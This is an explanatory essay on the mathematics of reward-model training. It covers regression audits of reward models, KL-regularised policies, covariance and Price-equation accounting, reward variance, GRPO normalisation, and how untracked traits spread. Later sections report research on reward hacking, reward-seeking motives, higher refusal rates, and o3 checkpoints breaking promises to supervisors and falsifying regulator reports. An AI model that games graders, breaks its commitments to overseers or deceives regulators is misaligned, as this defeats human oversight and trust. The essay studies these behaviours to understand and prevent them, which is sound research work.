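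In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) applied this to Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and to a small open reward model from OpenAssistant. GPT-4 labelled each answer for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features, which the developers wanted to reward, and the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoilers". The researchers compared the reward model with an earlier version that had not been trained on this dataset.

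Training raised the coefficient for harmlessness, a target feature, from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence, a spoiler, from 1.40 to 0.81. All else equal, the later model would give a harmless answer about an 89% chance of being preferred to a harmful one, and an eloquent answer would still have about a 69% chance against a plain one.

The later model still gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26% of pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. Some of this disagreement is probably due to noise in the human choices. In the pairs that both versions of the model got wrong, GPT-4's labels agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% in the pairs that both versions got right. Revel and colleagues also had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone, and the reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to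 71%. Only changes in how positive the answers sounded had a statistically significant link to new errors.

A regression depends on its labels, and Revel and colleagues found that different language models sometimes labelled the same features differently. Like reward model training, it also cannot separate the effects of length and correctness if the long answers in the sample are always the correct ones. To address this, SEAL dropped any feature when the others predicted more than 80% of its variance.

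Features that nobody labeled can also cause problems. PRISM contains answers from 21 language models, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote an answer was among the strongest predictors of how well their reward models performed. The reward models never received this information directly, so they must have inferred it from style. Some of this reliance may be legitimate, since the models people prefer often do write better answers. The researchers caution that their regressions show associations and do not establish what causes the scores.

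### Reward models with inspectable weights

Another approach is to build the reward model so that its features and weights are open to inspection. The Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model, or SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, places a sparse autoencoder halfway through a language model and discards the later layers. The score is then a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features:

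r(x, y) = Σ w_i · z_i(x, y),

where z_i is the strength of feature i at the final token and w_i is its weight. For the 8-billion-parameter version, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any answer.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on 50 million passages of web text, then froze its encoder and trained the earlier layers and the weights on about 80,000 preference comparisons. To work out what a feature represents, they collected texts that activated it and asked GPT-4o to describe what the texts had in common. One feature, with a weight of +0.0008, responds to calculations and programming, and another responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

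With this design, an active feature with zero weight is unused by definition, and changing a feature's weight can change the score only for answers in which that feature is active. The labels are less certain than the weights, because a short description may not cover everything that activates a feature. We also can't tell from a weight alone why training produced it. The calculation feature could have a positive weight because technical detail made answers better, or because the better answers in the comparisons happened to be technical. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparisons in which the more technical answer is worse.

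## How differences in reward become changes in behaviour

How much a difference in reward changes the policy depends on the size of the difference, on β, and on what else the high-scoring answers have in common. The calculation is exact when the policy reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from its starting point, but real training only approximates this. Geodesic's post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes one departure from this ideal, "rich-get-richer dynamics".

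### Answers with equal rewards keep their odds

For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sums run over all possible answers y. To find the maximum, give each answer the weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the total of these weights. Dividing by Z turns the weights into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

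Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. With this expression in place of r(y), the π_ref terms cancel and the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy does not affect β log Z. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

Now divide the probability of one answer by that of another. Z cancels, which leaves

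π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the answers keep their starting odds, whatever the value of β.

Answers with equal rewards do not necessarily keep their starting probabilities. Suppose a policy gives answer A 30% of the time, answer B 10% of the time and other answers 60% of the time. A and B each get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the weights of A and B by e², or about 7.4. A rises to 62.3% and B to 20.8%, so A is still three times as likely as B. If A is honest and B is dishonest, but the reward model cannot distinguish them, training has doubled the frequency of the dishonest answer.

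The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out this correspondence for any process that repeatedly multiplies frequencies by a weight and rescales them. Evidence equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their odds unchanged.

Neural reward models rarely produce exact ties, so small differences in reward matter more in practice. Their effect depends on β. A difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.2 at β = 0.5 but by 7.4 at β = 0.05. A feature with a tiny weight in the reward can therefore have little effect when β is high and a large effect when β is low, which allows the policy to move further.

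### How fast a trait spreads

The second result concerns a trait's frequency across all the answers to a prompt. Let t(y) be 1 if answer y has the trait and 0 if not, so the average of t is the trait's frequency. Let s = 1/β, which is zero at the starting policy and grows as the KL penalty weakens. Let π_s be the best policy at a given s.

The logarithm of an answer's probability is

log π_s(y) = log π_ref(y) + s · r(y) − log Z(s).

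As s increases, the first term stays constant and the second grows at the rate r(y). The third changes at the rate

(1/Z) · Σ π_ref(y) r(y) exp(s · r(y)),

which is the average reward under π_s. So

d/ds log π_s(y) = r(y) − average reward.

The right-hand side is the answer's advantage. Multiplying by π_s(y) gives the change in the probability itself, and summing over the answers that have the trait gives

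d/ds (frequency of the trait) = Σ t(y) π_s(y) [r(y) − average reward] = Cov(t, r).

The covariance is the average of t · r minus the average of t times the average of r, all under the current policy. For a trait that is either present or absent, with frequency q, it equals

q(1 − q) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

Under this formula, the trait spreads if answers that have it get higher rewards on average, for whatever reason. The reward model doesn't need to read the trait itself.

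Evolutionary biologists use a closely related formula, the Price equation, to track how a trait's average changes in a population. The change is the sum of two terms, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* labels selection and transmission. The selection term is the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. The transmission term covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring. It is zero in the idealised calculation, where answers change in frequency but their text stays the same. The paper also cautions that the Price equation is only a form of accounting, which splits up a change once the fitnesses are known but does not predict the fitnesses. The covariance formula has the same limitation, since one has to measure the covariance again whenever the policy changes.

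### Polished answers and correct answers

Suppose half of a policy's answers to a prompt are polished. 60% of the polished answers and 40% of the unpolished ones are correct, so half of all the answers are correct. The reward model reads only polish, and gives polished answers a reward of 1 and unpolished answers a reward of 0.

At β = 0.5, each polished answer's weight grows by a factor of e². Polished answers therefore make up e² / (e² + 1), or 88.1%, of the total. All polished answers have the same reward, so their relative odds don't change and 60% of them are still correct. Likewise, 40% of the unpolished answers are still correct. The overall rate of correct answers is 0.881 × 60% + 0.119 × 40%, or about 57.6%.

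| β | Polished | Correct | Covariance of correctness and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.050 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 54.6% | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 57.6% | 0.021 |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 59.6% | 0.004 |

Correctness cannot exceed 60%, because even a policy that gave only polished answers would be correct 60% of the time. As unpolished answers disappear, there is less variation in reward to select on, so the covariance shrinks towards zero.

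A developer who tracked only correctness would see it rise by 7.6 points and might conclude that the reward model could recognise correct answers. The plateau would be some evidence that it cannot. A controlled edit that corrected an answer without polishing it would confirm this, because the reward model's score would stay the same.

The improvement also depends on whether the starting policy's polished answers are correct more often than its unpolished ones, which the reward model does not influence. If 40% of the polished answers and 60% of the unpolished ones had been correct, the same reward model at the same β would have lowered correctness from 50% to 42.4%. If the reward were instead 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, correctness would reach 88.1% at β = 0.5 and approach 100% as β fell.

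The same reasoning puts a ceiling on how common any trait can become. Within an equal-score set, training preserves the share of answers that have the trait. The trait's overall frequency is an average of these shares, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If every answer in an equal-score set has the trait, the ceiling is 100%.

Even a slight sensitivity to correctness in the reward removes the 60% ceiling. If a correct answer earns an extra 0.05, the share of polished answers that are correct rises from 60% to 62.4% at β = 0.5, and to 80.3% at β = 0.05. Training also makes the policy correct more often when the reward reads only polish, but no further than the share of polished answers that were already correct.

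### The correlation has to hold within a prompt

Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant covariance is the average of the covariances within each prompt. Pooling data across prompts can give a misleading estimate of it.

In a hypothetical set of prompts, half are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 80% of answers are polished and two thirds are correct. On hard prompts, 20% are polished and one third are correct. Within each group, polished and unpolished answers are equally likely to be correct.

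Pooling all the answers gives the same figures as the example above. Half the answers are polished, and 60% of the polished answers and 40% of the unpolished ones are correct. But the covariance is now zero for every prompt, so training on polish would leave correctness at 50% for every value of β. A correlation measured across a whole dataset is therefore not enough to predict whether rewarding one trait will make another more common, and a developer needs several answers to each prompt.

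### Habits that help across many tasks

A trait can be a habit of reasoning that may not be visible in the final answer, such as checking one's work or thinking about how the grader will score the result. A program that checks only the last line of a solution cannot detect such a habit, but the habit can still become more common if it makes the last line more likely to pass.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The researchers want to bring measurements to a debate that has mostly relied on qualitative arguments, and to find the pressures that favour misaligned traits so that developers can address the causes. They report verifying the framework empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.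 The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly.

Variety in training environments might matter because it changes how many updates a local skill receives. If a training run has 10,000 updates, all from one environment, a skill that is useful only there can benefit from all of them. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such skill gets 100. A habit that helps in every environment, and carries over fully between them, gets 10,000 updates in both cases.

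*Physics of RL*, a post with a toy model of this competition, treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not. If q is the probability of reward-seeking, S the average reward of attempts that use it and L the average reward of the others, the covariance formula gives a selection pressure of q(1 − q)(S − L). Reward-seeking becomes more likely while S is larger than L. But L rises as the model learns local skills, and if it reaches S while q is still small, the pressure disappears. Training on more environments helps reward-seeking more than it helps local skills, because only reward-seeking transfers between environments, so S stays above L for longer.

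In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it took for reward-seeking to dominate. The boundary between runs where it dominated and runs where it didn't was roughly a straight line when both quantities were on logarithmic scales. These results depend on the assumptions that reward-seeking earns more on average at first and transfers at least as well as local skills. The post does not establish either assumption for real models, and it presents the effect of environment variety as a hypothesis.

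Evidence from trained models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that their grader would reward one behaviour and that someone else, such as the user, wanted another. Versions from later in the reinforcement learning run favoured the rewarded behaviour more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. Each experiment compared checkpoints from a single training pipeline, so neither shows what would have happened with more or less varied tasks.

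### Low reward variance slows learning

The covariance formula also applies to the reward itself. With r in place of t, it shows that the average reward grows at a rate equal to the variance of the reward:

d/ds (average reward) = Cov(r, r) = Var(r).

The variance of the reward also limits how fast every other trait can change, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations of the trait and the reward. A trait that is either present or absent has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. If a reward model's scores for the answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.01, no such trait's frequency can change by more than half a percentage point when 1/β increases by 1.

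Razin and colleagues prove a related limit for policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. They define reward variance for a given prompt and policy, and show that it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn at random from the policy. Reward variance is low when the reward model scores the policy's likely answers almost equally, even if it would give very different scores to answers that the policy never produces.

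Their main theorem says that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly once training begins and speeding up progress. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

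An accurate reward model can have low variance, because moving its scores closer together does not change their order. Razin and colleagues prove that an inaccurate model can train a policy more effectively than an accurate one. They construct a reward model that gives a high reward to a single good answer and ranks nearly all the others wrongly. The policy quickly learns to give the good answer, in a time inversely proportional to that answer's starting probability. The proof covers only a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every answer.

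To see whether the effect occurs in practice, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several rewards. The true reward was ArmoRM, an existing reward model. They trained five proxies on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different mixture of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, with the same rankings but smaller gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale so that their variances were comparable.

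| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward even faster than training on the true reward itself.

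Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the compressed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Its inclusion helps to explain accuracy's negative correlation.

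Over longer runs, accuracy mattered more. Policies trained on proxies stopped improving sooner, and their true reward sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also generally reached a given level of true reward while moving less far from the starting policy. A high-variance reward model makes the policy change quickly, but the change is useful only if the reward tracks something developers want. In another of the paper's experiments, RM-Gemma-2B, a publicly available reward model, had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

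Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and in the same experiment the best reward model differed from one starting policy to another. For the policy to learn from a feature, the reward model must be able to read it, and it must vary among the answers the policy actually gives. For example, a reward model that is good at distinguishing polite answers from rude ones can teach politeness to a policy that is sometimes rude, but it has no such difference to reward if the policy is always polite.

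With pass-or-fail grading, the reward variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an answer passes. It is highest when the policy passes half the time. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes three signals for choosing training problems. All three peak at a 50% pass rate and therefore rank problems in the same order.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. For a large group, the push on a trait then becomes

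Cov(t, r) / sd(r) = sd(t) × correlation(t, r),

where sd stands for standard deviation. The overall size of the reward differences no longer matters. If every score were a hundred times smaller, the advantages would be the same.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group removes much of the disadvantage of a reward model whose scores for a prompt are close together but in the right proportions. It cannot help when every answer in the group has the same score. The main experiments by Razin and colleagues used an algorithm called RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but does not normally divide by the standard deviation.

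If the policy solves a problem with probability p and rewards are pass-or-fail, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the push towards passing from p(1 − p) to the square root of p(1 − p). A problem that the policy solves 10% of the time gets 36% of the maximum push without division and 60% with it. Division therefore shifts some training effort from problems of medium difficulty to very easy and very hard ones.

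The effect on minor features is easier to see when a reward depends on two traits. Let

r = 1.0 · a + 0.1 · b,

where a is 1 if the answer is correct, b is 1 if it contains a bulleted list, and both are otherwise 0. Suppose the traits are independent and equally variable, with variance v. The variance of the reward is then (1.0² + 0.1²) · v = 1.01v. The correlation of each trait with the reward is its weight divided by √1.01, which gives about 0.995 for correctness and 0.10 for lists. Correctness gets ten times the push, just as it would without division.

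But this ratio holds only while correctness varies. If the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect, only lists cause differences in reward. The correlation between lists and reward then rises from 0.10 to 1, and the push on lists becomes ten times as strong. Without division, the push would have stayed the same, because the covariance of lists with the reward is 0.1v whether or not correctness varies.

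So a spurious feature with a small weight, such as the use of lists, can have a weak effect early in training and a strong one later, once the policy has learned the main feature and the answers in most groups no longer differ in it. The reward model's weight on lists stays the same throughout. Division also magnifies random errors in the scores. If all the answers in a group are equally good and their scores differ only by noise of about 0.01, division turns that noise into advantages of ordinary size, and the policy moves towards whichever answers happened to score higher.

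## What happens to behaviour that the reward does not register

If two answers earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps their relative odds unchanged. But real training stops before reaching that policy, sometimes omits the penalty, and adjusts weights that the model uses for all its answers. So a trait that the reward model cannot detect may become much more or less common. It may grow because it was already common (amplification), because the policy represents it much like a rewarded trait (spillover), or because it tends to accompany a rewarded trait (correlation). It may shrink because it competes with rewarded traits for a limited resource (sacrifice).

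### Amplification

Geodesic studied amplification in a toy policy that chooses among three actions. Each action i has its own adjustable number θ_i, called a logit, and the policy chooses it with probability π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j). Two of the actions earn the same high reward and the third earns less. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes each logit at the rate

dθ_i/dt = π_i · A_i,

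where A_i is the action's advantage. The factor π_i appears because an action affects the update only when the policy samples it. Two actions with the same reward have the same advantage, A, but the likelier one gets the larger update:

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = A · (π₁ − π₂).

If A is positive and action 1 is more likely, action 1's lead grows, and the larger lead makes the next update favour it more strongly. Geodesic proves that the ratio never stops rising under exact gradients.

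In the earlier equal-odds example, answers A and B each earned a reward of 1 and all other answers earned 0. If that policy follows this gradient in very small steps, with no KL penalty, the frequencies of its answers change as follows.

| Other answers | A | B | B if A and B had kept their starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 34% | 54% | 12% | 17% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 22% |
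| 1% | 95% | 4% | 25% |

Suppose behaviours A and B both earn full reward, but A starts out more common. B becomes slightly more common at first, then declines as A replaces it. If the only difference between them is that A is honest and B is not, the policy ends up almost entirely honest, even though the reward model cannot read honesty. If B starts out more common instead, the policy ends up almost entirely dishonest.

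Equally bad answers all have the same negative advantage, and the same formula makes the most likely one lose probability fastest. Training against several bad habits with the same penalty therefore reduces the common ones first, and the rarer ones make up a growing share of the bad behaviour that remains.

In this toy setting, a KL penalty would eventually return A and B to their starting odds, because the penalised objective has only one best policy. Without the penalty, training has no tendency to restore those odds.

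With exact gradients, two equally rewarded actions that start out equally likely stay equally likely. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so chance can make one action more likely than the other. Suppose A and B each have a 20% chance and a group contains four answers. In 56% of groups, one of the two appears and the other doesn't, so the update favours only the one that appeared and makes it more likely to appear in the next group. Geodesic simulated 20 runs from a symmetrical start, and they ended with very different mixtures of the two actions. Larger samples and smaller steps reduced the spread. A developer who sees a trait that the reward model doesn't read rise in a single training run therefore can't tell whether training favours it. Repeating the run with different random seeds would help show whether it does.

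A behaviour that starts out more common can also grow faster for a while than one with a higher reward. In Geodesic's example, a model can properly solve 80% of its tasks but also has a hack that always passes, so the two approaches earn average rewards of 0.8 and 1. If the model initially attempts proper solutions 30% of the time, hacks 1% of the time and earns nothing otherwise, its average reward is 0.25, and the logit for proper solutions grows 22 times as fast as the one for hacking. But hacking still earns more, and with enough training it takes over. In a similar setting, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that a likely answer with a mediocre reward can delay progress towards a better one for arbitrarily long.

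Some amplification happens even when the reward carries no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard set of problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards reflected correct answers. They trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability beyond about 1.2 times its previous value. A token with a 10% chance hits this limit at 12%, but a token with a 90% chance can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. Clipping therefore restricts upward pushes only on unlikely tokens, so random pushes no longer cancel out.

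This model increasingly reasoned in computer code without running it, going from 65% of answers to over 90%. Its accuracy also rose, because it was more accurate when it reasoned this way. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards, as one would expect if the gain came from a habit particular to Qwen.

### Spillover

Geodesic's policy has a separate parameter for each action, so reinforcing one action affects the others only by taking probability from them. Language models share weights across answers. Shang and colleagues analyse a policy with a simple form of sharing. It describes each answer y by a vector of features, written ψ(y) here to distinguish it from the reward model's φ. The answer's logit is ψ(y)·θ, and all answers share the same parameters θ. Their Proposition 1 gives the rate at which training on the reward changes this logit:

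π(y) A(y) ‖ψ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) A(z) ψ(z)·ψ(y),

where the sum runs over all the other answers z. The left-hand term is the effect of the answer's own reward. Each term in the sum is the effect of another answer's reward, in proportion to the inner product of the two answers' features. If every feature vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the sum vanishes and leaves Geodesic's π(y) A(y).

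Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer X cites official guidance correctly, has a probability of 20% and an advantage of 0.5. Answer Z invents a study, has a probability of 20% and an advantage of −0.5. Answer Y admits to being unsure, and its reward is exactly average, so its advantage is zero. All the feature vectors have length 1, and ψ(Y) has an inner product of 0.8 with ψ(X) and 0.1 with ψ(Z). If no other answers contribute, Y's logit rises at the rate

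0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.07,

although Y's own reward contributes nothing. Y could even earn slightly less than average and still become more common.

The reward model's features φ limit which answers can get different advantages, but the policy's features ψ determine how training on those answers changes the probabilities of other answers. Two policies with different ψ can therefore change in different ways under the same reward. If ψ also depends on the prompt, the same algebra applies to answers to other prompts, including prompts that never appear in training.

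The proposition assumes a single prompt, exact gradients, and fixed features. In a neural network the features change during training, so similarities measured before training may become unreliable. The proposition also doesn't identify which answers a real language model represents as similar, so researchers have to find that out by experiment.

Experiments on harmful spillover have had mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* compares several of them. In one, supervised fine-tuning on insecure code led models to give malicious advice and behave deceptively in unrelated conversations. In another, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), models first learned about reward hacks from synthetic documents and then trained in real coding environments that they could hack. These models later cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged work.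 The post itself reports hacking without egregious misalignment when reinforcement learning is the only training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found less spillover with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the undesirable behaviour is acceptable. The grader can reward the same hack with or without this instruction, but the model learns different things from it in each case, so the reward alone would not have been enough to predict the wider effect.

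### Correlation

The covariance formula implies that a trait the reward model does not read also spreads if it tends to accompany higher rewards within a prompt. This correlation is easier to check in advance than spillover, because a developer can sample answers, score them, and compare the averages, whereas measuring spillover requires information about the policy's internal features or gradients. However, a measured correlation covers only the training prompts. Removing one feature from the reward can also shift the training pressure to another, for example from length to confident wording.

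The language of a model's reasoning may be one behaviour that the reward does not register. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result and usually ignores the written reasoning before it. Models trained this way sometimes drift into reasoning in strange or seemingly nonsensical language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that RLVR permits unlimited drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does not. He found drift specifically when models trained on new kinds of reasoning task that the base model could not solve.

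Koller also proves that one cannot constrain the drift without constraining the expected reward. If the reward did not depend on language at all, a developer could require ordinary English without lowering the reward. So some of the unusual language must occur in reasoning that leads to better answers, even though the grader never reads that language. Training therefore tends to favour it, and a separate penalty on strange wording would compete with the reward for correct results.

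### Sacrifice

Correlation depends on which traits happen to occur together in a policy's answers, but a limited resource can create a trade-off between two traits in any policy. If a model has a fixed number of tokens, using more of them to solve a problem leaves fewer for explaining the solution.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this situation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Their model has several attributes that people value, and an optimiser whose proxy reward depends on only some of them. They assume that:

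- more of any attribute makes people better off, if the others stay the same;
- more of any attribute also uses more of a shared, limited resource;
- the proxy reward always rises with the attributes it includes;
- each attribute has a minimum value.

If optimisation converges under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. This happens even if the proxy does not penalise those attributes, because the optimiser can raise the proxy's value by moving the resources they use to attributes the proxy includes.

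Suppose a policy divides 100 units of effort between solving (s) and explaining (e). The true reward is √s + √e, but the grader measures only √s.

| Stage | Solving | Explaining | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with effort to spare | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| The budget runs out | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| End of optimisation | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first the policy solves problems better without explaining them any worse, and the true reward rises by half. Once the budget runs out, the policy can improve its score only by cutting the explanations. The proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, though they did not test for this cause.

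How much harm this does depends on how bad the outcome is when the omitted attribute is at its minimum. In the example, an answer with no explanation is still worth 10. If the true reward were log s + log e, the answer's value would fall without limit as e approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off. They also show that people can do better by updating the proxy during optimisation or by using a reward that can refer to all the attributes.

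The theorem's assumptions fit some traits of language models better than others. Explanations, source checks and tests all use tokens, so under a tight length limit they can compete with whatever the grader scores. But a polite phrase uses very few tokens, and admitting an error may add none. Some unscored habits, such as writing out intermediate steps, also help with the scored task, so training can reinforce them. A KL penalty or an early stop can also keep the policy from reaching the extreme that the theorem describes.

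### Grading 5% of the data

OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits is a hard test for the claim that training can teach only what the reward can measure. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* large improvements in behaviour that their graders had never scored. They described 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that put these traits under pressure. The conversations covered 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

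They then replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same compute. On new conversations of the same kind, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which used different tasks and graders, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three regressions were statistically significant.

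In a narrower version, all the beneficial-trait conversations were about health. The model trained on them beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding the cheat rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although no grader in the added data had scored a coding answer.

This result refutes the claim if it means that training changes only the behaviour its graders assess. But the graders did assess truthfulness and caution in the health conversations, and a control experiment suggests that this mattered. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the beneficial-trait reward improved significantly on seven.

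Spillover is the most natural explanation. If the policy represents an invented medical citation and a faked test result similarly, penalising one also discourages the other. The narrower claim that the reward cannot select between answers it scores equally still holds. The experiment shows that a feature the reward detects in one setting can change behaviour in many others, but not that training can reliably teach a trait that no grader detects anywhere.

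The separate evaluations may also overlap, even though they cover different subjects. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of only 0.107, but a single common factor accounted for 28.2% of their variation, more than expected by chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of the evaluations may partly measure the same tendency towards honesty. If so, the graders had been measuring the relevant trait all along, in a different setting.

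Some of the improvement could have come from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, although the average gain there was only 3.6 points. The real-user results make it less likely that the model only learned to behave well in artificial tests.

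The trained model also improved at graduate-level science questions, from 71.5% to 76.2%, and at software engineering tasks, from 23.4% to 30.5%. These gains make the alignment results harder to interpret, because a more careful or capable model may score better on some alignment evaluations without having become more honest.

If spillover depends on the policy's features, the same training should work better on some models than on others. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own synthetic training data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, and replicated the main results, including the transfer to new domains. Results on other models were much weaker. They suspect that their data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to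 improve. Differences in how the models represent the traits could also explain the weaker results, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

### Motives that look the same in training

A motive can be harder to detect than a trait, because two models may give the same answers for different reasons. One model might write good code to help the user, and another because it expects that code to score well. If both always give the same answers in training, any reward based only on those answers will be the same for both.

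Geodesic modelled this case with three patterns of thinking. One usually fails at the task, while an aligned pattern and a misaligned pattern succeed equally often. The mathematics is the same as for the three actions, so whichever successful pattern starts out more common becomes even more common. The researchers ran the model from three starting mixtures and got identical curves for success in training. Away from the training task, where the misaligned pattern behaves differently, only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern turned out well. Geodesic presents this as an illustration and does not claim that language models behave the same way, but it cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who deliberately built such mixtures into language models and saw similar learning.

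Ties like this may be uncommon, because graders make mistakes. On the behavioural selection view, a motive gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A model that wants to help the user loses reward whenever a faulty test rejects a correct program. A model that wants reward would satisfy the test anyway. So would a model with a long-term goal that treats high scores as a way to get deployed, and so might one with a patchwork of narrow habits, each suited to one kind of task. Reward alone does not distinguish between these last three, so the outcome also depends on what the model learned in pretraining and on which motives are simplest for the network to represent.

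Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in the o3 experiment mentioned earlier, whose checkpoints came from a run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic articles, memos and other documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences.

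A model that learned only what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing, so it could follow the grader while trying to help the user. This ambiguity goes away when what the grader rewards conflicts with what someone else wants.

The models then worked on a coding task that required a certain tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The figures measure how often each copy broke its promise.

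| Checkpoint | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Most of the gap came from the other copy, which largely stopped breaking its promise after training on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. A second test, in which models could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

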